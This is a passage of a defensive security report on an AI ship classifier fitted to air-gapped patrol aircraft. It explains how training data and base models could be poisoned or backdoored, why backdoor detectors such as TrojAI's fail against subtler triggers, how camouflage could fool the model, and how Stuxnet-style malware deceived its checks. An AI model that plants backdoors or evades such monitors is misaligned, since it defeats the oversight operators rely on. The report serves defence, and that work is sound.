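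Simulated images create a different weakness. If the air force has only 30 photographs of a rare missile boat, the contractor might generate another 400 images from a 3D model. An error or a deliberate mark in the 3D model would appear in all 400.

The base model is the part the air force can check least. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the U.S. National Security Agency and American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, explains how outsiders can alter large web datasets. Some of these datasets list the web addresses of pictures instead of storing the pictures themselves. When a site's owner lets its address expire, someone else can buy the address and put different pictures there. Buying enough addresses for an effective attack could cost about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. An attacker might also poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia by editing it just before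 one of its scheduled copies is made.

Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove what a base model has learned. Reese and colleagues recount that the first published backdoor attack on image classifiers survived when developers adapted the model to a new task. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a backdoor in a base model for identifying individual radio transmitters. The attacker planted it using only radio data unrelated to the final task. Still, someone who poisons public photographs cannot easily know which air force will use the resulting model, or for what. A stolen list of the contractor's software would make such an attack far more practical.

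An opponent can also influence the training images without access to any computer. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the U.S. Air Force, warns that camouflage and deception can poison both training images and their labels. An article from the Modern War Institute at the U.S. Military Academy compares this to the fictitious army that the Allies used to mislead German analysts before the Normandy landings. It suggests that an enemy could paint a symbol such as a red star on vehicles it expects others to photograph. If a model learned to identify the vehicles by the star, the enemy could remove it when war began.

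At sea, a navy could mark fishing boats and later put the same mark on a missile boat. The photographs of the fishing boats would all be genuine and correctly labelled. The plan could easily fail, because a model that already recognises fishing boats by their shape is unlikely to learn the mark, and the navy would not know which photographs the air force had used. No public source documents such an operation against a military model, but the Lieber Institute's opinion essay *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) urges the United States to poison its adversaries' military AI.

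An air gap stops an attacker from altering the model over a network once it is on the aircraft. It does not protect against poisoned training data, and it may help a backdoor last. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data weakened the trigger, but the model gets no such training on board because its weights stay fixed until the next update. All 40 aircraft also carry the same file, so a trigger that works on one should work on all.

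### How many images to inspect

Suppose that an inspector picks $n$ of the 5,000 images at random, that $k$ of the 5,000 are poisoned, and that the inspector recognises a poisoned image with probability $r$. The chance of finding at least one is approximately

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{rn}{5000}\right)^{k}$$

If 50 images are poisoned and the inspector recognizes every poisoned image they check, checking 300 images gives a chance of $1 - 0.94^{50}$, or about 95 percent, of finding at least one. If only five are poisoned, the inspector has to check about 2,250 images for a 95 percent chance. The table shows the number of images to check for that chance, rounded to the nearest 50.

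| Chance of recognising a poisoned image | 50 poisoned images | 5 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 2,250 |
| 50% | 600 | 4,500 |
| 20% | 1,450 | Impossible; checking all 5,000 gives 67% |

An attacker might plausibly aim to poison 50 images in a set of 5,000, or 1 percent. Salmi and Bogucka poisoned 5 percent of their signals, and the 2020 review cites an attack on malware detectors that needed about 2 percent. Reese and colleagues mention rates as low as 0.005 percent, but that would be a quarter of one image here, so such low rates mean little for small datasets.

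The air force could check all 5,000 images instead of a sample. At one minute per image, this would take one person about 83 hours, or two working weeks. It would be better to spend that time having someone outside the contractor label every image without seeing the original labels, then investigating each disagreement. This would expose most relabelled warships. Checking a million photographs used to train a base model would take one person about eight years at the same rate.

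The weak point is the recognition rate $r$, which may be close to zero for a clean-label image with faint changes, because the picture looks normal and the label is right. A staged photograph contains nothing false to recognise. The inspector can still look for markings that appear suspiciously often in one class, but would have to compare hundreds of pictures instead of judging them one at a time.

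### Searching a finished model

If inspection of the images misses the poison, the air force can still search the model. Trying every possible trigger is hopeless, as the National Academies point out. Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the model to a trigger that would fool it:

1. Choose a target class, say "fishing boat", and collect clean images of other ships.
2. Lay a patch over each image and calculate how a small change in each of its pixels would affect the score for "fishing boat".
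3. Adjust the patch to raise that score and to make the patch smaller, and repeat until it changes most of the labels.
4. Do the same for every other class and compare the patches.

Training adjusts the weights while the images stay the same, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. In symbols, it solves

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_i \ell\Big(f_\theta\big((1-m)\odot x_i + m \odot p\big),\; t\Big) + \lambda \sum_j m_j$$

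where $p$ is the pattern, $t$ is the target class, and $m$ is a mask with a value from 0 to 1 at each pixel, which determines how much of the original image the pattern covers. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The last term penalises large patches, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. In a normal model, turning a destroyer into a fishing boat should require changing much of the picture. If a few pixels are enough for one class and not for the others, the model may have a backdoor.

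The method assumes that the trigger is small and looks much the same each time. It is poorly suited to triggers such as a deck crane that varies from ship to ship or a change spread thinly over the whole image.

Weight analysis checks a model for backdoors without running it. Engineers collect many models that they know to be clean or backdoored, calculate statistics from the weights of each, and train a second program to tell the two groups apart. The method is fast, but it requires many example models, and the air force has only one ship classifier. A training set from TrojAI, an American research programme, contained 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. The air force could train a similar collection of ship classifiers, since each would be small, but they would have to resemble the contractor's model closely.

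Activation analysis examines the intermediate numbers, called activations, that a model calculates for each image. The model may label both a real fishing boat and a mislabelled warship "fishing boat", but their activations differ. If an engineer groups the training images by their activations, the poisoned ones may form a separate cluster. A related method checks each new image while the model is in use. One TrojAI team compared activations with those from 300 reference images and correctly classified about 90 percent of images as triggered or clean. A 10 percent error rate would be unacceptable on an aircraft that takes thousands of pictures per flight.

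### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, began the TrojAI programme in 2020. Its test team built sets of clean and backdoored models, and competing research teams submitted detectors without seeing the final test models. The main score, AUC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

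Reese and colleagues describe trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach. A team led by Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.92 in four rounds on image classifiers in 2020 and 2021. An Indiana University team scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of the same rounds, so the details of the method matter a great deal. Purdue later reached 0.96 and 0.93 on object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. Older scanners averaged 50 hours to check one of those models, while Purdue's took a few minutes.

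These scores are good for research but weak grounds for certifying a model. Suppose 1 percent of the models an air force buys have a backdoor, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of clean ones. An alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1 percent to about 8 percent, and a clean result would lower it to about 0.1 percent. Neither result is conclusive, but an alarm would justify asking the contractor to retrain from a different base model.

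Detectors also tended to fit the particular models in each round, and changes in training settings could make them perform worse. The test team examined language models whose triggers worked less reliably than the programme's rules required. Four detectors had scored a perfect 1 on the standard test, but the worst result on these weaker backdoors was close to guessing. That experiment involved only 12 models. In a separate experiment on question-answering models, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05.

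The final report calls large language models a security crisis that makes traditional detection obsolete, even though four teams achieved perfect scores at detecting backdoors in them in a 2024 round. The scores do not contradict the report, because that round used strong, fairly simple backdoors, while an attacker could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. A buyer should not take a perfect score as evidence that a detector would find backdoors with such triggers.

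Clean models also set off false alarms, because many had learned shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit some of these shortcuts much like a deliberate backdoor. Such an alarm would still be useful for the patrol aircraft, because if a patch of harbour wall makes the model label frigates as tankers, the crew gets the wrong label whether or not anyone intended it.

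Engineers may find a backdoor and still be unable to remove it. Retraining the model, deleting suspicious parts of it and correcting its activations all made triggers succeed less often in tests, but Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved. For a language model that cost millions to train, a partial repair may be the only affordable choice. The ship classifier is small enough to discard and train again from scratch, if the air force knows which data to leave out.

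### Records that make poisoned data traceable

The allied guidance of May 2025 mainly covers how to keep such records. NSA and its partners recommend a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not change old ones. Every dataset should have a hash, and anyone who revises the data should sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developers should stop and audit it.

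Each ledger entry for the aircraft's 5,000 images could record the flight, the camera, the labeller and any later cropping or brightness correction. If an inspector then found one suspicious label, the air force could pull every image that labeller had worked on and have someone else relabel them. Without the ledger, it might have to discard the whole set. The ledger would not expose a scene staged by an opponent, because the camera would record and sign those images like any others.

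The guidance also urges buyers to require certificates stating that datasets and base models contain no known compromised data. A contractor could sign one for the ship images, but the university laboratory that gave away the base model has no contract with the air force and little reason to sign. Because the certificates cover only known compromises, they would not rule out undiscovered poisoning. The air force could avoid relying on the laboratory's model by training its own on archived reconnaissance images, if it has enough of them.

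The guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, including slightly altered copies of existing images. Five months later, Souly and colleagues cast doubt on this advice by showing that far larger amounts of clean text barely weakened their backdoors. Copying can also make the problem worse, because a program that makes ten variants of every image also makes ten variants of each poisoned one.

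The guidance also treats a sudden change in a model's performance as a sign of attack and a slow decline as a sign that real-world conditions have changed. That may help detect general degradation, but a backdoored model performs normally until the trigger appears.

Another of its suggestions, combining several models, suits the patrol aircraft better. The air force could train a second classifier from an unrelated base model, with labels from a different company, and run it on the ground over each flight's recordings. Analysts would review any ships the two models classified differently. One dishonest labeller or one poisoned base model would affect only one classifier, but staged photographs could mislead both if both learned from the same archive.

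## Carrying models and updates across an air gap

Even when a model is clean, someone has to carry it to 40 aircraft that have no network connection, and do so again each time the contractor retrains it. Each delivery crosses the air gap, and so does every image the contractor needs sent back.

### How software reaches an isolated aircraft

The simplest way for technicians to bring software aboard is on removable media, such as memory sticks and discs. They can also plug a maintenance laptop into a port on the equipment to load new software and read fault records. A data loader, which is a portable box or a cartridge slot in the cockpit, is more restricted and copies files into the onboard computers in a fixed format. On the ground, staff use a standalone computer called a transfer station to scan each incoming file and copy it to a clean disc or drive that stays on the secure side of the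 air gap.

Models and updates usually pass through several devices to cross an air gap, and an attacker needs to control only one of them. A laptop is the most useful one to control because it can run any program. A memory stick is also a risk because it contains a small processor that an attacker can reprogram so that a computer treats the stick as a keyboard and accepts its keystrokes. A write-once disc has no processor, and nobody can add files to it after the recorder has finalized it.

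### Agent.btz, Stuxnet and later cases

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. A worm called agent.btz copied itself from the drive to a network run by U.S. Central Command, then spread through classified and unclassified systems. Removing it took the Pentagon nearly 14 months, according to Brookings' *insiders doubt 2008 pentagon hack was foreign spy attack*. The military banned all removable storage, but Threatpost reports that it eventually lifted the ban. Isolated computers still need maps and updates, which makes a total ban hard to sustain.

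William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The insiders interviewed for the Brookings article doubted this. The worm was reportedly a variant of a known one that copied itself to any drive plugged into an infected computer. If the insiders are right, the case is more worrying for a maintenance crew, because a common worm reached classified networks without anyone targeting them.

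The Stuxnet malware, which security researchers discovered in 2010, targeted and damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Infected memory sticks could carry it to the Windows computers that engineers used to program the plant's industrial controllers. When an engineer sent a program to a controller, Stuxnet changed it on the way. If the engineer then read the program back to check it, Stuxnet displayed the original. Some of its files had valid digital signatures, made with keys that the attackers had apparently stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

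The patrol aircraft has the same arrangement, with a maintenance laptop in place of the engineer's computer and the AI card in place of the controller. A technician who uses the laptop to confirm that the card received the right file could be deceived in the same way, so the card has to check the file itself.

Later attackers have used the same route. The security company ESET studied 17 sets of spying tools that could pass data secretly between an air-gapped network and an attacker. SecurityWeek reports that all 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows, and that four had emerged in the year before the study. ESET also found that a group called GoldenJackal had stolen information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. These cases include only malware that somebody found, so they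 are weak evidence about attacks through insiders or suppliers. They do suggest looking first at the laptops and transfer stations around the card, because these probably run Windows, while the card may well run Linux.

### What a model adds to the traffic

The mission computer's software rarely changes. If each of the 40 aircraft receives one load every two years, technicians perform 500 loads in 25 years. A model needs updating more often, because navies launch new ships and repaint old ones. Four model updates a year would require 4,000 loads over the same period.

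| | Mission computer software | Model updates |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | One every two years | Four a year |
| Releases in 25 years | 12 or 13 | 100 |
| Loads across 40 aircraft | 500 | 4,000 |

The number of releases matters as much as the number of loads. An error at the contractor's office, such as a poisoned dataset, can enter with each new release and reach the whole fleet. If one release in 1,000 were bad, the chance of at least one bad release in 25 years would be about 1 percent on the slower schedule and 10 percent on the faster one. An infected laptop at one base is a danger at each load but usually affects fewer aircraft. If a laptop infected one load in 10,000, the chance of at least one infected load over the same period would be about 5 percent on the slower schedule and 33 percent on the faster one. Nobody has published real rates, so these figures only illustrate how the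 risk grows.

Reviewers also cannot check a retrained model by reading what changed since the last release, as they can with ordinary software. A small repair to a conventional program might change 50 lines, which an engineer can read beside the old ones. Retraining changes nearly every number in the weights file. The ship classifier's file holds about 10 million weights, which would take almost a year to read at one per second, eight hours a day.

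Retraining also needs new images from the aircraft. If the squadron copied images from each aircraft once a month, it would make 12,000 outward transfers in 25 years, three times the number of model loads. The drive would travel back and forth between the card and an office with an internet connection. The tools in ESET's study needed such a drive to bring in instructions on one trip and carry stolen data out on the next.

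The squadron can avoid that by never letting a drive return. Three thousand uncompressed one-megapixel images take up three gigabytes and fit on one DVD, so a recorder could burn each month's selection to a write-once disc. Malware on the card could still hide mission data in the images, but its operator would have no easy way to send it new commands.

### The transfer, step by step

A release can go wrong at every stage of its journey, and some failures leave hardly any trace.

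1. Build. The contractor retrains and converts the model, then packs the weights, the list of ship classes and the image settings into one numbered release. If a developer packs new weights with an old class list, the card may label tankers as frigates although every file is genuine. The pre-flight test on images with known answers would expose this.
2. Sign. The contractor signs the whole release at source, using a key on a separate device. A thief who steals the key, or an insider who slips in a different file, gets a perfectly valid signature. If the device counts its signatures, a count of 31 against 30 known releases would reveal the extra one. The count reveals nothing if the thief has copied the key itself.
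3. Scan. Staff at the base open the release on a transfer station, refuse unexpected file formats and search for malware. An outdated scanner gives no sign of what it misses, so the base should keep a copy of each release and scan it again after every scanner update.
4. Stage. Staff copy the release to write-once discs and lock them away until the aircraft are ready. An infected station might add a file, or someone might pick up last year's disc. A second computer that has never touched the station can calculate the hash again and show the difference.
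5. Verify on the aircraft. The card checks the signature and the release number before it installs anything. A damaged file produces an obvious error, but a disabled check doesn't, because every load then appears to succeed. Technicians can find this out by occasionally giving the card a deliberately damaged file, which it should reject.
6. Keep the previous version. The card writes the new release to a spare storage area and switches to it only after a self-test. If the new release crashes, the card restarts with the old one. The sign of trouble is an old release number after a load that seemed to work.
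7. Log. The technician and the card each record the aircraft, the release, its hash and the time. People forget entries, and an intruder may delete them. Someone at headquarters has to compare the two records, since a log that nobody reads will not reveal that one aircraft in 40 missed an update.

The card should calculate the hash from the copy in its own storage. If it checked the file on the disc and then copied it, a faulty or malicious loader could supply a good file for the check and a different one for the installation.

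### Checking a signature without a network

The card needs no connection to check a signature, because all it requires is the contractor's public key. In RSA, a widely used method from 1977, the contractor secretly chooses two large prime numbers $p$ and $q$ and publishes their product $n$ with a second number, $e$. Anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can easily calculate the secret number $d$. If $h$ is the hash of the release, the contractor calculates the signature $s$, and the card tests it:

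$$s = h^d \bmod n \qquad\qquad s^e \bmod n = h$$

Here "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Take $p$ = 3 and $q$ = 11, so $n$ = 33, and let $e$ = 3. The secret number is then $d$ = 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$ = 20. If the hash is 4, the signature is 16, the remainder when 4⁷ = 16,384 is divided by 33. To check the signature, the card divides 16³ = 4,096 by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. A forger who works out that 33 is 3 × 11 can find $d$ and sign anything, so the primes must be large enough that nobody can recover them from $n$. In practice the signing program also adds fixed padding to the hash.

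The card has no network connection, so warnings that a key is no longer safe have to be delivered by hand. Each release should therefore include a list of cancelled keys. The card should also hold a second public key from the start, with the matching private key kept unused in an air force safe. If the card held only one key, cancelling it would leave the card unable to accept another release.

All of this works only if an intruder cannot replace the public key stored in the card, so manufacturers often build the key, or its hash, into memory that no program can rewrite. Engineers call this a hardware root of trust.

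### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose that release 7 contains a flaw that lets a specially made image take over the card, and that release 8 fixes it. The contractor's signature on release 7 remains valid, so an attacker with access to the maintenance port could reinstall that release and then use the flaw. A hurried technician with an old disc could also reinstall it by mistake. In either case, the card would accept the file, the model would work normally and the log would record a successful load. The only clue would be that one aircraft reported release 7 while the others reported release 8.

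Rollback protection prevents this with a number that can only rise. The card stores the lowest release it may accept, $m$, and each release contains its own number $v$ and a minimum $r$, both covered by the signature. The card installs a release only if

$$v \ge m$$

and, once the release has proved itself, replaces $m$ with the larger of $m$ and $r$.

The separate minimum lets the air force keep the previous version as a fallback. If release 8 only adds a new class of ship, the contractor sets $r$ = 7, and the crew can go back to release 7 if release 8 performs badly. If release 8 repairs a dangerous flaw, the contractor sets $r$ = 8. The card should raise $m$ only after several successful flights, because raising it at once would prevent the crew from going back if the repair was faulty. Until then, an attacker who can make release 8 crash might force the card to restart with release 7.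 For a serious flaw, the air force could shorten the wait to a single ground test and accept that a failure would leave the crew without the classifier until release 9.

A spare card that has been in a warehouse since release 3 still has its old minimum and will accept release 7, so the depot has to load the current release before it sends the card to a squadron.

### Signing keys that must last 25 years

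A key chosen today has to resist attackers in the 2050s. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) shows how much easier a key can become to break over time. In 1999 the Netscape web browser came with a 512-bit RSA key that it used to check websites' identities. McPherrin recovered the key's two primes 27 years later, in 32 hours on a desktop computer.

Larger keys can now be broken too. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number from RSA Security's published list of challenge numbers. The previous record, from 2020, was 829 bits. Lu used a known algorithm, and AI coding agents helped adapt the software to graphics processors. The work would have taken one graphics processor about 4,900 days and was worth roughly $414,000 (Root.cz, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). Sixteen days later,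 Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). That took ten days and about 30 processor-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

Many old systems use 1024-bit keys. McPherrin warns that a government or another organisation with many computers might now be able to factor one. A standard formula for the best public algorithm, the general number field sieve, gives a rough idea of the effort:

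$$\text{work} \approx \exp\!\left(1.923\,(\ln n)^{1/3}(\ln \ln n)^{2/3}\right)$$

By this formula, factoring a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, or some 900 processor-years. Ten thousand graphics processors would need about a month, which would cost just under $30 million at the prices of the 862-bit run. The formula leaves out memory, which becomes a serious obstacle at this size, but a state that wanted to reach a rival's aircraft could afford several times that amount. A 2048-bit key would take tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit number. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers 2048-bit keys out of reach of ordinary computers.

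Some attackers may not need to factor the key. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) describes an attack that forged 1024-bit signatures with 1,380 years of processor time, spread over about five months. It works only on unpadded signatures, which few systems use. The attacker must also get the signing device to answer an enormous number of requests, perhaps billions (Tom's Hardware, *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*). A contractor whose device signs four releases a year could easily notice that many requests if the device counts every one.

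In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind extended this work to some padded signatures. Padding stops helping if the attacker controls about half or more of the signed block, according to the Russian report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026). Forging a software update this way would probably be difficult, because the signed block contains a hash, which an attacker cannot choose freely. The agents also found a way to share work between keys, so that factoring each additional 1024-bit key takes one-thirtieth of the computation that earlier methods required. That is a bigger concern for an air force with dozens of old suppliers, each with its own 1024-bit key. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

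In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public but are keeping the details secret, so an engineer choosing a key cannot tell whether the public factoring records are still a reliable guide to RSA's strength.

### American rules for quantum-resistant signatures

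A large quantum computer could factor 2048-bit keys, so governments are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that such a machine is not known to solve quickly. The NSA lists the required algorithms for American military and intelligence systems in CNSA 2.0. In 2022 it told the owners of those systems to start using these algorithms for new software and firmware signatures by 2025, according to FCW's *How NSA plans to shield high-impact systems against quantum threats* (2022).

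On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged owners and suppliers to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency wants them to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, and that the systems concerned include weapons equipment. The agency's reason, quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), is that the algorithms used for these may be "difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". This applies closely to the patrol aircraft. If the card's chip can check only RSA signatures when it boots, no later software release can change that, and the air force would have to replace 40 cards.

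New commercial equipment for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and by 2030 the government plans to phase out legacy systems that cannot run them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. Few air forces will retire an aircraft just because it cannot run a new signature algorithm. The NSA's advice allows for exceptions, telling owners to isolate and monitor whatever they cannot upgrade, as iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre allows more time, asking large organisations for a plan by 2028 and a finished migration by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

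The replacement may not last 25 years either. CNSA 2.0 requires ML-DSA-87 for signatures in general, and the security of ML-DSA-87 depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind this standard and a related one. iTnews reports that an independent panel of cryptographers judged the attack to fall far short of breaking either. CNSA 2.0 also includes signatures for software and firmware that use only hash functions and do not depend on lattices. Each key for these signatures can sign only a limited number of times, but the limit can be set far above the 100 releases this aircraft needs.

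The air force could require both kinds of signature on every release, so that a forger would have to break two unrelated methods. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes up less than five kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a 10-megabyte model. Finding a rugged card whose hardware supports both is harder, so the air force should ask about this before buying one. If no such card exists, the data loader could check the second signature before it passes a release to the card, but someone who plugged another device into the card's port would bypass that check.

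A longer key does not prevent theft, and Stuxnet's makers apparently stole the signing keys they used. An attacker who forges a signature must also get the file to the aircraft. So in the first years, guarding the signing device and the laptops will prevent more attacks than a stronger algorithm. The algorithm still deserves early attention because the air force can tighten its procedures in any year but may be unable to change which signatures the chip accepts.

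### How often to update

Sending updates across the air gap less often makes it safer, because malware has fewer chances to get aboard and testers have more time to check each release. Officials told American auditors in 2018 that fully testing a single patch could take months, so with quarterly releases, testers might still be working on one when the next arrived. Updates also do not always improve a model, since retraining can make it worse at recognising ships it previously identified correctly.

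Delaying updates also carries risk. If flaws are discovered at random times, the average wait for a repair is half the interval between releases, or a year on a two-year schedule and about six weeks on a quarterly one. During that time, an enemy who has found a paint scheme that fools the model can use it against all 40 aircraft.

The two sides are partly arguing about different files. New weights do not fix a flaw in the driver, so an air force could update its model every three months and still fly with a driver that has been vulnerable for years. A driver flaw is more urgent if an attacker can reach it. If the driver is behind a one-way camera link and a gateway, most of its flaws would be hard to exploit in flight, and a flaw in the maintenance software would matter more.

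For the patrol aircraft, one planned release a year seems the better choice, with new weights and any library or driver fixes tested together. The air force should also be able to issue emergency releases for serious flaws and for disguises an enemy is already using. Over 25 years, the planned releases would require 1,000 loads, and ten emergency releases would add 400. Together, that is about a third of the 4,000 loads that quarterly updates require. If analysts on the ground found the model misidentifying important new ships within months of each release, the air force would have good reason to update more often.

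## Testing the upgraded system against an attacker

Before installing each release, the air force has to find out whether the aircraft still works as it did before the upgrade, whether an intruder can break into the AI card, and whether an enemy can fool the model. These questions need separate tests because a card could pass one and fail another.

### Checking that the old aircraft still works

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether the change broke anything. For the patrol aircraft, engineers could run the same simulated mission with and without the card and compare recordings of the data bus. Radar and navigation messages should arrive as often as before, and the display should respond as quickly. They would also measure heat, power and electrical noise, because the designers of the equipment bay did not plan for a graphics processor. Then they would cause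 failures on purpose, for example by cutting the card's power in the middle of a message or sending labels at ten times the permitted rate.

This testing is best done on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects a real mission computer to simulated sensors and displays. But old mission computers are hard to spare. If an air force has three spares and needs two to keep the fleet flying, the rig gets the third, and testers will hesitate to try anything that might damage it. A software emulator costs less, and engineers can copy it freely. But it may execute every instruction correctly and still get the timing wrong, and a new device on the bus is more likely to disturb timing than anything else.

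The mission computer's source code may also be missing, perhaps because the manufacturer closed or kept only the compiled program. Without the source code, engineers cannot read how the program handles an undefined class of ship. They can only send it inputs and observe the outputs. The gateway makes this manageable because testers can try every possible label. If a label crashes the mission computer, engineers may be unable to repair the old program, so the gateway has to block that label.

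### Trying to break in

The Pentagon's ordinary cyber tests begin with cooperative stages, in which testers look for weaknesses with the developers' help. They end with adversarial stages, in which a red team authorized to act as the enemy attacks the system. Bastian (2025) describes this sequence in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* and notes that the Pentagon has no equivalent for attacks on AI.

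On the patrol aircraft, testers in the cooperative stage would look for open ports, default passwords and known flaws in the card's libraries and drivers. The red team could then start from a technician's laptop or a disc of updates and try to reach the mission computer. The air force should also give a second team full control of the card from the start. Otherwise, if the red team spent its whole week failing to break into the card, the gateway behind it would never be tested.

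The National Academies advise testers to add attacks on the AI component's availability, integrity and confidentiality. On the aircraft, that means trying to stop the classifier, change its labels and copy its weights. In their view, ordinary intrusion often remains the larger threat, so the AI tests should not use up the whole budget.

Testers can check whether the system detects attacks as well as whether it blocks them. The National Academies suggest making a model fail through a simulated backdoor and seeing whether the monitor detects the failure. The squadron could load a release that labels every tanker as a frigate and measure how long the pre-flight test or the crew takes to detect the error.

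People who can do all this are scarce. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, calls for more red teams and for cyber testers with more expertise in AI, networks with unusual protocols, and systems that exchange mission data by radio. A single test of an old patrol aircraft with an AI card could require all of that expertise.

### How an evasion attack works

An evasion attack can succeed with very small changes to an image. A simple classifier might multiply each of a million pixels by a weight and add up the results to get a score for "warship". If the weights have an average size of 0.00001, changing one pixel by one brightness level changes the score by about 0.00001. Changing every pixel by one level in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 10, but a person would see no difference in the image. Real image classifiers are more complicated,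 but their layers also add up large numbers of small contributions.

An attacker who can edit the image solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

As in the data-poisoning formula, $\ell$ measures the model's error on image $x$, whose correct label is $y$. The change $\delta$ can alter each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker finds $\delta$ with much the same search engineers use to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger.

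A foreign navy cannot edit the pixels in the patrol aircraft's camera, but it can paint its own ships. The pattern then has to work in whatever conditions the aircraft meets it, so the attacker looks for the pattern $p$ with the highest average error:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(R(x,p,t)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The function $R$ draws ship $x$ with pattern $p$ under conditions $t$, which include distance, angle, light and haze. $T$ is the range of conditions the attacker expects. In practice, a program draws a few hundred views, averages the effect of each change to the pattern, and leaves out colours that paint cannot reproduce.

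An attacker might alter a few markings on an object, cover a small area of it with a printed patch, or camouflage its whole hull. An attacker can also target the sensor by projecting light, broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals, or transmitting radio energy that disturbs a radar.

Both formulas include the model weights, $\theta$. An attacker without the weights can query the model with many images and learn from its outputs, or train a substitute model and hope that a pattern that fools the substitute also fools the original. The navy in this example cannot query the aircraft's classifier, so it would have to use a substitute unless it stole the weights or recovered them from a lost aircraft.

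### From the test track to a moving target

In 2017, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues ran the best-known physical evasion experiment, which both Bastian and the National Academies cite. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their target model classified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 percent of video frames taken from a moving car. Movement alone therefore does not defeat such attacks. But the researchers knew the model's weights, and the model had only one camera's view of a stationary sign.

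Even at that rate, the attack fails on about one frame in seven, so a camera that takes ten frames per second would get one or two usable frames each second. Software that reports the most common label across frames would still be wrong, but software that alerts the crew whenever any frame looks like a warship would probably catch the ship. It would also raise many more false alarms.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals, gives several reasons why laboratory results may not apply to military equipment. Light and weather vary, and the observer and the target both move, which changes the distance and angle between them. Each sensor processes images differently, and a printed pattern never exactly matches the one on the attacker's screen.

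At sea, distance would blur a painted pattern just as it would a painted backdoor trigger. If one pixel of the patrol aircraft's camera covers 25 centimetres of a ship at 5 kilometres, it covers a metre at 20 kilometres. Stripes half a metre wide would be visible at 5 kilometres but blur into grey at 20. The navy could paint wider stripes, but a person would notice those more easily.

Extra sensors make some attacks harder and others easier. Suppose a painted pattern fools a vehicle's colour camera in 85 percent of encounters, and a separate trick independently fools its thermal camera in 30 percent. An attacker who has to fool both, perhaps to hide a tank, succeeds about 26 percent of the time. If the vehicle brakes whenever either camera reports an obstacle, an attacker who only wants to stop it needs to fool just one, and succeeds about 90 percent of the time. The patrol aircraft's classifier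 uses a single camera, so it has no such protection apart from any check against the radar.

### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA is now paying for tests under more realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the programme's public description, researchers usually try such attacks in simulations or relatively well-controlled physical settings, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The description says the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

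SABER is to run for 24 months. Contractors develop ways of attacking AI, and a government-led red team uses them on vehicles that other DARPA and government research teams have already built. Each of SABER's two exercises consists of four experiments over nine months, and each experiment lasts at least a week. The calendar dates in the table are based on the assumption that the schedule began with the February 2026 contracts.

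| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Self-driving ground vehicle | Self-flying drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical and thermal cameras |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Place, for planning | Seattle | West Point, New York |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
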